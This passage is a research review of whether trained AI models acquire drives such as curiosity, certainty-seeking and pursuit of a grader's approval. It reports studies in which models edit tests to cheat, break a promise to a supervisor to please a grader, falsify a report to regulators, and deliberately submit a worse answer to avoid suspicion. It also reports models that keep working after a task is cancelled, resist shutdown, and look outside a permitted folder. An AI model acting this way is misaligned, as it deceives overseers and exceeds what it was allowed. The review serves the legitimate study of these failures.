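Curiosity-driven agents are rewarded for prediction errors instead of accurate predictions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for errors in predicting what would happen after they acted, not for points in the games they played. As the predictor learns what happens in a place, that place becomes less rewarding and the agent moves on. Agents using one version of the method still scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

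Curious agents sometimes behave just like surprise-avoiding ones. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the curious agent tried to stay alive because losing would return it to the familiar starting wall. In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding agent stayed alive to avoid unfamiliar states, while curious agents built ever more varied piles and played worse over time. Watching an agent play one game may therefore not reveal whether it seeks or avoids surprise.

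A curiosity reward based on prediction error fails when some errors can't be reduced. Suppose a television switches to one of 100 channels at random each time the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor has a surprise of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats at each press. The reward for pressing the button never falls below this loss floor, while the reward for exploring an ordinary room falls towards zero.

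Burda and colleagues put a noisy television in a maze of nine rooms, where agents also earned a reward for finding a goal. The television drastically slowed learning, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent rewarded for novelty with one that pursued a specified goal. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television, even after it had found the goal. It could still earn the novelty reward at that point, so its behavior only resembles continuing after a task is finished.

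*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing ignorance, which more experience can reduce, with randomness, which it can't. One solution is to reward only the part of the error that experience can reduce. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) trained a second network to estimate the irreducible error for each place and subtracted that estimate from the total error. They tested this on a grid in which half the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the predictor's final error on the learnable half.

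| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above the estimated floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true floor | 1.74 |

Predicting 50% for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error had learned almost nothing useful. Within a few thousand steps it was spending all its time among the random cells. The agent with the estimated floor spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. Its reward also runs out once it has learned what it can, even though the random cells remain unpredictable.

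### Language models that help to produce their own data

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that language models now help produce their own training data by influencing which prompts and responses exist and which ones developers keep. They therefore influence what they later have to predict. Whether they get credit for that influence depends on the training method.

Ordinary prediction training on a model's own text gives no such credit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real text and text from its previous version. With unlimited data, each round multiplies the model's error by the share of model-written text. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model that starts with an estimate of 60% and trains on 90% model-written tosses reaches 61% after one round and 66.5% after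 ten. If all the tosses come from the model, its estimate stays at 60%. The model could reduce its loss to almost nothing by writing only heads, but this training doesn't push it to do so.

Progress is much slower if developers keep all the old data. Hardt shows that when real text makes up a tenth of the data added each round, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

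When a model is retrained on a limited sample of its own text, that text can become more predictable by chance. Suppose a model predicts heads with 60% probability and is refit each round to ten coin tosses it generated. Eventually all ten tosses will match, and from then on the model will produce only that result. Across many runs, it ends on heads 60% of the time, as expected from undirected drift. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model is steering toward predictable text. Hardt cites work in which repeated training on generated text made models degenerate, and other work in which fresh or accumulated real data kept them stable.

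A model can also have influence through conversations with users, because a user's next message depends on the model's answer. If developers later train on stored conversations with the ordinary prediction loss, the messages are already fixed, so the model gets no credit for having shaped them. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations can give that credit, but the reward may depend on something other than predictability, such as the user's approval.

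Choosing between versions of a model can act as an outer loop. If a company scores each version by its prediction loss on that version's own conversations, a version that had made its users repetitive would have an advantage. Testing all versions on the same stored conversations removes that advantage. Krueger and colleagues' recommender experiment shows that such selection can work on simulated readers, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real users.

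The clearest case of full credit is a recent family of methods that reward a language model for its own certainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that exploration methods usually do the opposite and encourage uncertainty. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained models on maths problems without telling them which answers were right. The reward was the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's prediction, averaged over the tokens of its response. This training raised a small Qwen model's score on one maths test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on correct answers. On a programming test, it raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct maths answers lowered it slightly.

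Certainty helps only while it correlates with correctness. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and that minimizing entropy may eventually make it overconfident and worse at reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training that simply minimized entropy collapsed.

The absence of an upper limit does not explain that collapse, because Zhao and colleagues' measure of certainty has no upper limit and was a more stable reward than low entropy in their experiments. Entropy can't fall below zero, so a reward for lowering it is limited. With two options, moving from 99% to 99.99% confidence lowers the entropy only from 0.056 to 0.001 nats, while their measure rises from 1.6 to 3.9.

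Even so, the model learned to exploit it when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, it began ending its answers with a second, already solved problem. The extra text was easy to be certain about, so it raised the average, and accuracy on the real problems collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model did the scoring. Adding the solved problem is the kind of steering towards predictable text that researchers test for in base models, and here the reward directly reinforced it.

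## Does reinforcement learning make models pursue their grader's approval?

The model that padded its answers with already solved problems was reward hacking, which means it had found an unintended way to raise its score. A model can do this without any notion that something is scoring it. A reward-seeking model must have some idea of what its grader rewards and choose its behaviour accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip, a narrow habit that raises its score even if it never thinks about the grader. A reward-seeking model that expects its grader to reward honest work might never cheat.

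Reward-seeking is the motive most closely tied to the training signal, so it is a natural place to look for evidence that unreached targets leave models with a drive for more of what training gave them.

A model's ordinary behaviour rarely shows whether it is pursuing its grader's approval. If a user wants honest bug reports and the grader rewards them, a model that aims to help the user and one that aims for the grader's approval will both write honest reports, and training will reinforce both equally. They behave differently only when the user and the grader disagree, or seem to the model to disagree. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

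However, stating the disagreement in the prompt does not reliably measure the motive, because a capable model may recognize the test and tailor its answer to the testers. The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run. Both tended to favor the grader, but which version did so more depended on where in the prompt the conflict appeared. They therefore developed a method that changes what a model believes before the test begins.

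### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a language model writes about 4,600 news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents set in a world where OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. It writes about as many in which OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which do the same job in several lines. The researchers train one copy of the model under test on both sets of documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then give both copies the same programming problems.

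The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

If the two copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the leadership.

The documents have to include an opposing preference because models infer what one authority wants from what another wants. In early experiments, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want it to comply, and used comprehensions. A model that wanted to please users could likewise assume that they share the grader's tastes. If the documents say that users want the opposite,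 a wish to please users no longer explains why the model follows the grader's preference. The documents also never show AI models acting on the preferences, so the tested model has no such behaviour to copy.

The researchers repeated the procedure with single or double quotation marks and with two styles of error handling. None of these choices affects whether a program is correct. They also compared every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law.

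A rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the main comparison uses log-odds, ln(rate/(1 − rate)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is an increase of 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99.5% is an increase of 1.40.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 versions with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets presented the coding task as part of a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

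Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints against each of the three other authorities. The estimated probability of a real rise was almost 1 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The probability of a rise was 0.62 for users against the leadership, 0.84 for the leadership against European law and 0.98 for users against European law, so that last gap may have risen slightly too. A general increase in deference to authorities would have changed these gaps more.

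The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose. On a set of longer programming exercises, the evidence for a rise was weak for all three opponents.

The researchers then tested a higher-stakes choice, between finishing a task and being honest. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, a model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and to get them it must promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

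| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run the tests. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. In another test, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

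The late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same rate before it saw the documents. It may therefore have already assumed that its grader rewarded completion, and documents that said otherwise made it far more honest. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect regardless of who the documents said valued it.

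### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might follow the grader more often only because it recalls the documents more often. In the ten sets of tasks with dilemmas, the invented preferences appeared in about 11% of the late checkpoint's longest reasoning traces, compared with about 1% of the early one's. Among answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gap still rose on average. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, and none on several, so the check covers only part of the evidence.

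Reward-seeking may also improve recall. When the researchers trained models to please a particular authority, each model recalled that authority's preferences best. The o3 checkpoints thought about the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. A model inclined to please its grader has more reason to think about the grader, so removing every effect of recall could remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

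Another possibility is that a model that is better at programming associates code more closely with graders than with users or company leaders. The researchers suggest testing this with tasks where the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, but have not done so. The rise on tasks with dilemmas counts somewhat against this explanation, although those tasks also involved writing code.

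The strongest reason for caution is that the result comes from a single training run. The different result that vigji reported for Olmo doesn't settle whether the rise is general. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a new model may show no effect either because it isn't reward-seeking or because the documents didn't change its beliefs.

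### Checks on models with known motives

To test whether the method detects what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favored the authority it was trained to please over every other. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

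The method worked less well for the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader over users on the other three sets of tasks. But the original model leaned towards the grader on all four sets, and the training moved it towards users on all of them. The method therefore detected the direction of the change even where the planted loyalty was too weak to reverse the original lean.

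Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained separately to hack their rewards. The training rewarded code that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. The table shows the grader gap, averaged over the three opposing authorities, when models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems.

| Model | Original model | Trained to hack |
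|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the two models matches Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader. Learning to hack rewards seems to have made these models more reward-seeking in general.

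However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hacking, because the original models didn't get the extra reinforcement learning. A third copy, trained for equally long on tests it couldn't edit, would show how much of the increase came from hacking rather than from further training of any kind.

### Grader awareness in system cards

Developers' reports show that models think about graders in ordinary training too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the tests it ran before releasing the model, includes examples from early in training. When asked to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, the model listed what "the grader" would probably check, although the task didn't mention a grader. In another, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model speculated that the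 grader's clock might be set to an earlier one.

The model could have inferred that it was being graded from clues such as a bare computer with one usable application and unusually detailed instructions. In these cases it was right, since it was in training. But Anthropic considers the examples concerning because they suggest that, at this stage, the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

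A model may also represent its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's internal activity at fifty random tokens in each. One system translated that activity into short descriptions, and another judged whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they concerned a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic thinks this could be an underestimate because it examined so few tokens, but it doesn't fully trust the automated judgments.

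Much of this awareness may be harmless, just as a student who knows that an exam will be marked can still want to understand the subject. Anthropic therefore looked for cases where the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader, and found them in about 0.5% of all sampled episodes. Some of these cases may also be benign, because the figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

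Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports higher figures from Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5. In coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and exploited the grader in 6%. These figures cover selected environments, so they can't show that Fable 5 was generally more aware of graders than Opus 4.8. According to Digital Applied, the awareness affected how the model presented its work, including how much it hedged, but not the code itself.

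Some evidence suggests that such representations influence behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during Fable 5's training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation was therefore probably not just a by-product, but this result doesn't show whether the model would side with its grader against a user.

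### After safety training and without a grader

The o3 results come from checkpoints without safety training, so we can't infer from them how the released o3 behaves. Safety training may reduce reward-seeking, but it may also teach a model which behaviour its safety grader rewards. A model that correctly anticipates that grader will score as well as a model that shares the developers' aims, so training won't favour either one. The researchers cite preliminary evidence that safety training carries over less well to new situations when a model is more aware of its graders.

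The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, still leaned towards the grader in the contrastive tests. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had safety training too, but only with the less reliable method of stating the conflict in the prompt. When the conflict appeared in the developer's instructions, GPT-5.5 leaned clearly towards the grader. When it appeared in the user's message, the gap was 40 points against users and 19 against OpenAI's leadership. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden task changed these gaps to −5 and −9. Safety training had evidently not made the model indifferent to the grader, but its response depended so heavily on the wording that these gaps are weak evidence of how strong any underlying motive is.

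For Opus 4.8, Anthropic found no clear cases of the early, explicit reasoning about graders in the final model. The 5% estimate doesn't show whether unspoken awareness also declined, because it is an average over training. The final model misled users about its success less often than earlier models, so awareness of graders during training didn't lead to worse behaviour overall.

A model can act on beliefs about a grader without seeing one. The prompts for the short Python problems in the o3 tests contained only a request for a function, but in one transcript the late checkpoint concluded that the setting resembled training and chose the quotation marks it thought the grader liked. However, coding problems closely resemble reinforcement learning tasks, and none of these experiments measured whether the same model would think about a grader while helping someone plan a holiday.

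A model that sought approval only to avoid being retrained would lose that reason to behave well once it believed nobody was grading it. The contrastive method can't distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake, because both follow their grader when they expect to be graded.

### Does it matter whether the target was reachable?

The o3 experiment varied the amount of training, and the experiment with reward hackers compared models before and after training. None of the studies described here varied whether the target could be reached. However, the reward hackers' target could be fully reached, because their training rewarded solutions that passed the tests, and a model can't do better than pass. They could pass by editing the tests, yet their grader gaps grew. So an open-ended reward doesn't seem necessary for reward-seeking, although it might strengthen it.

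The grader gap also measures something narrower than a persistent drive. It is a form of the conflict test, and a late o3 checkpoint gives a worrying result on it by breaking a promise in order to satisfy its grader. The evidence on breadth is limited because the experiments relied mostly on short coding tasks. They also include no completion test. Once a program uses single quotation marks throughout, a grader that rewards them can't raise the score any further, so the result can't show whether the model would keep going.

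Wanting approval may even lead a model to aim for less than the maximum score. In a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it thought a perfect score would look suspicious. This was a serious failure of honesty, but the model gave up part of its score to satisfy an imagined checker. Redwood Research points out that a wish for a high score could be easy to satisfy, since developers could assign one without changing the deployed model's weights.

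Researchers could test the effect of reachability by adapting the proposed shop experiment, in which only one of two copies of a model has a capped reward. They would train both copies to make programs run faster, and the capped copy would earn the full reward once a program ran twice as fast as a reference version. They would have to prevent both copies from cheating, because learning to hack rewards may itself increase the grader gap.

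They could then use the contrastive documents to measure each copy's grader gap. If the uncapped copy had a larger gap, that would be evidence that an open-ended reward strengthens reward-seeking. If the gaps were equal, the amount of training would better explain the rise in o3. A difference of a few points would mean little without several training runs of each kind. When the researchers repeated the belief training five times for one setting, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, even though the five sets of documents largely overlapped.

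Researchers could also test whether the same two copies stop once a task is complete. They would ask each copy for a program that runs in under a second, tell it when it had succeeded, and leave it free to continue. If only the uncapped copy kept optimizing the program, the open-ended reward would have left it with a habit of continuing. The grader gap would help show whether that copy also pursued the grader's approval.

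## How agents behave when the goal is open-ended or impossible

A deployed agent is given a goal in words and may go beyond what that goal asks for. If it is told to make as much money as possible, making a lot of money doesn't by itself go beyond the goal. Goals that call for a limited amount of something, and goals that no honest method can reach, give better evidence of whether an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do.

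### Keeping a quantity on target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models maximize without limit when a task calls for moderation. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went through four text-only simulations, with ten runs per model and 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current numbers and its latest reward, and replied with an amount to consume or harvest.

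In the simplest simulation, the model must keep one level in its simulated body near a target while random changes push it up and down. The second has two such levels, which don't affect each other. In the third, the model harvests potatoes that regrow more slowly when few are left. In the fourth, it divides up to ten units per step between two resources. Each additional unit of a resource earns less than the one before, so an even split earns the most.

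Both models mostly managed a single target, waiting when the level was too high. With two targets, they often managed both well for a while, then consumed one resource far beyond what they needed. In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini ended 10,978 units above a target of 100. Only the random changes can lower a level, and they never removed more than 7 units at a time in the published steps. At that rate, even if the model had stopped consuming, it would have needed more than 1,500 steps to return to the target.

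In the simulation with two competing resources, both models tended to settle on one and neglect the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 units of the first resource and 1,105 of the second, although the researchers had told it that balancing the two was beneficial. If the reward for each resource grew with the logarithm of its total, one more unit of the first would have earned almost nine times as much as one more unit of the second.

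It is hard to know how common these failures were, because the paper doesn't report how often they occurred and the researchers picked the published excerpts to illustrate them. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages would hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect different resources in different runs. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but the researchers could still have counted the ones that failed.

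Both models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint* proposes follow-up work, such as giving the record of a run to a model with public weights, in the hope that that model's internal activity will help explain what happened in the original one.

### Maximizing or continuing a pattern

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. One is that models fall back on unlimited maximizing when they are uncertain, which the two researchers regard as the default assumption of reinforcement learning. This would be close to a persistent drive. Another is what they call self-imitation, in which a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent answers and gives less weight to its instructions.

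The numbers from the most extreme run favour self-imitation:

| Step | Amount consumed | Distance above target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 34 | 30 | 381 |
| 45 | 80 | 955 |
| 46 | 0 | 948 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

In the published steps from 31 onwards, each time the model consumed the resource, it took exactly 5 more units than the previous time. After the pause at step 46, it continued from where it had left off. This looks much more like continuing a sequence of numbers than maximizing consumption or reward. The simulation set no limit on consumption, so a model maximizing it could have requested a million units at once, and the rewards penalized the model for being far from the target.

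In another run, the same model consumed 10 units, then 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, while the level stayed more than 200 above the target. A maximizer would have had no reason to cut back, and a model correcting its mistake should have stopped consuming immediately.

GPT-4o mini also made the opposite mistake of harvesting too little. In one run, it was repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4 at step 34 and again at step 100, although the stock had reached its maximum and the model could have taken more. This run counts against a general drive for more, which should have shown up here too. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much in the same simulation, which fits maximizing better, but it did not use up the stock.

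However, self-imitation doesn't fully explain the failures, because the models could also see their earlier answers in the single-target simulation, where they rarely failed. A later revision of *BioBlue* adopts self-imitation as its main hypothesis but leaves open why the failures appear only with several objectives. Perhaps the right answer is obvious with a single number, but takes enough work with two that continuing the pattern is easier.

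The researchers also suggest that developers may train models on simple sums of several rewards, which would teach them that a large gain on one objective can make up for neglecting another. That might explain the simulation in which two resources compete for the same ten units. It explains the case with two targets less well, because overshooting one did nothing for the other. The researchers further suggest that long repetition shifts a model's internal state towards more extreme behaviour, but testing this would require measuring that state.

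To distinguish self-imitation from maximizing, researchers could show the models only the current numbers at each step, since these tasks don't require the models' earlier answers. If the escalation disappeared, the models had probably been copying their earlier answers. If it continued, the cause would have to be in the weights or the instructions.

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that the record of earlier steps contributes to failures on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 attempts by ten open models at tasks of different lengths and found that adding a memory system made the models less reliable on long tasks. The strongest models also broke down most often, which the paper attributes to their more ambitious strategies. These breakdowns on long runs are different from consuming without limit, though.

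### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models goals they couldn't reach honestly. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. The cheating rate is the share of these tasks that a model passed.

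Some versions of the tasks changed one expected answer. Others added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no ordinary program could pass both. When fixing bugs in real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time with one changed answer and 54% of the time with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote programs that detected a particular test and gave the answer it required.

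More capable models generally cheated more, but the measure counts only successful cheating, so a weaker model that tried to cheat and failed would look honest. Capability wasn't the only influence, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on tasks whose original versions were easier. If being far from a solution made models more desperate to pass, we might expect more cheating on harder tasks instead. The finding is only weak evidence against such an effect, because cheating on a complicated task can itself take a lot of work.

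### Instructions and permission to give up

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated on the short puzzles with contradictory tests. With looser instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest instructions told them to stop if they found a faulty test and explain the fault, not force the code to pass. This reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Much of GPT-5's cheating on these puzzles therefore came from how it understood the task.

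On the software projects, strict instructions had a smaller effect. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with looser wording and 54% with strict wording, and Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. However, the program that ran the models continued for a fixed number of turns and reported every failed submission back to them, even though the researchers had told them to stop if a test was faulty.

Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a run immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention.

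| Model | Cheating without the exit | Cheating with the exit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to give up had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models usually gave up when the set-up allowed it, with the same weights, so most of their apparent determination to pass came from run-time pressure. Repeated feedback also added a little pressure by itself. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%.

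The remaining 9% and 12% are harder to excuse, because those runs failed the conflict test despite having a clear instruction and an easy exit. We can't tell from the experiment whether the models wanted to pass or had simply learned to keep changing code until the tests stopped failing.

Later models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

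| Impossible tasks | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, warned not to cheat | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, neutral instructions | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Computer use, warned not to cheat | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The warning reduced cheating in three of the four comparisons, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with the warning when it used a computer. These tests used different tasks from ImpossibleBench, so the rates can't be compared directly.

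### Wanting to pass

An impossible test can also show how much success a model is aiming for. *Why do models task game* reports an experiment that gave DeepSeek v4 Pro six tests of a prime-number function, one of which wrongly required the function to reject 7. A correct function therefore passes only five. The model could read the script that calculated its reward. One version of the script gave no reward unless all six tests passed, and another gave credit for each test passed.

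The model cheated more often when there was no partial credit, but the size of the partial credit made no difference. It seems to have been avoiding total failure, a preference that a partial success can satisfy, rather than seeking the highest reward. A drive for the highest reward could explain why it cheated more without partial credit, since cheating then raised the reward from 0 to 1, compared with 5/6 to 1 when the partial credit was 5/6. But a model weighing the reward it could gain should have cheated almost as much with a very small partial credit as with none.

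In its written reasoning, the model often decided to submit an honest program and then wrote that it wanted to pass. The researchers repeatedly resampled five of the sentences about wanting to pass to see what the model did without them. Across the five, including the sentence raised the rate of cheating by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1 to 11). The model decided to cheat nearly as often after other sentences, so its statement that it wanted to pass is weak evidence of what caused the decision.

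Internal measurements may be more informative. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which Pihlakas and colleagues list among related findings, reported that repeated failure at software tests could lead a model to cheat, and that patterns of internal activity associated with desperation helped cause the cheating. An unreachable goal could plausibly produce pressure at run time in this way. This effect depends on failures during the current task and doesn't require the model to have fallen short of its target in training.

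Asking models about their motives is not a reliable way to learn them. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked. The models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood what was allowed.

### Continuing after an order to stop

A stronger sign of a drive would be an agent that keeps working after the people in charge no longer want the work. In another experiment from *Why do models task game*, the researchers asked models to make a chart program draw its first screen in under 150 milliseconds. Once a model had come close, they inserted a notice saying the project was cancelled, nobody would keep the changes and no further work was needed.

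DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working. Gemini did so even when the notice included a request to end the task immediately. In one example, DeepSeek had reached about 158 milliseconds and considered undoing its changes and stopping, but decided it was close enough to try one more thing.

These results suggest more than ordinary obedience, but the notice arrived partway through the run and didn't come from the user who set the task. A model might reasonably give it less weight, or suspect that the work could still be useful. Researchers could test this by having the original user cancel the task in a direct message.

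The models had not yet reached 150 milliseconds and might have stopped as soon as they did, so the experiment also doesn't fully test what they do once a goal is complete.

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models resisted being shut down while they still had a task to finish. AI safety researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. A model told to finish a set of problems may treat a shutdown as just another obstacle, especially if nobody has said which instruction takes priority.

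Researchers can test this reply. If ambiguity causes the resistance, it should disappear once the user states clearly that stopping takes priority over finishing, whereas a drive to finish or to stay in operation should leave some resistance. Gemini's behaviour after the cancelled project suggests that a clear request to stop is not always enough, although ignoring such a request is much less serious than disabling a shutdown.

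Experiments on self-preservation need similarly careful interpretation. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), some agents launched new copies when their own service faced termination, but keeping the service available was part of the task.

Models can also keep exploring during an easy task after they have what the user asked for. When researchers asked what a computer environment was for, Gemini 3.5 Flash investigated for an average of 13.6 steps and as many as 80, while DeepSeek v4 Pro averaged 4.9. In a separate test, they told Gemini to list the contents of a folder without looking outside it, but it frequently looked outside anyway. The researchers describe this as curiosity. It may be closer to a habit of gathering information, which would have been useful in many training tasks.

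### Goals with no upper limit

Business simulations give agents an open-ended goal directly. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine and tries to end with as much money as possible. It orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. The benchmark's successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes both as tests of whether an agent can act coherently over thousands of steps.

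In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. Some lost track of the business, which is more like stopping early than pursuing a goal too hard. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to when the model's context window filled up.

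An agent doesn't necessarily make more money with more computation either. In a correction to its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that the model did best on Vending-Bench at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum.

Researchers could test for a drive by changing the simulation's goal to earning $1,000 and then closing the business, even with customers waiting and stock left to sell. If the agent kept selling after confirming that it had $1,000, that would be evidence of a drive, which the ordinary version can't provide. Researchers would also need to rule out caution, since an agent might earn a little extra in case of an unexpected fee.

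When the instructions leave the goal unclear, models may fill it in for themselves. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a grid game in which agents had incomplete and unreliable information. The researchers never told the agents to maximize their score or to use few steps, but several seemed to adopt these aims in part and to balance them against finishing the game.

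On eight-by-eight grids, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family, finished more games but had more negative scores, which suggests that it accepted penalties to finish. If every model had a strong drive to maximize whatever score it could see, Flash should have protected its score better. But it may just have been worse at avoiding penalties, so the scores alone don't establish what it was aiming for.

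Another way to leave a goal open is to let the model set its own target. Seungpil Lee and colleagues did this with simulated slot machines in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025). Models went bankrupt considerably more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. They also chased losses, as some human gamblers do.

Pihlakas and colleagues see a possible connection with their own runs, because a gambler who keeps raising the stakes may also be continuing a pattern. But some of the rise in bankruptcies could come from the freedom to bet more. A player with $100 needs at least ten spins to lose everything on fixed $10 bets, but only one if free to choose the stake. To isolate the effect of self-set targets, researchers would have to compare models that choose a target with models that don't, while holding bet sizes fixed.

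### Incidents reported in 2026

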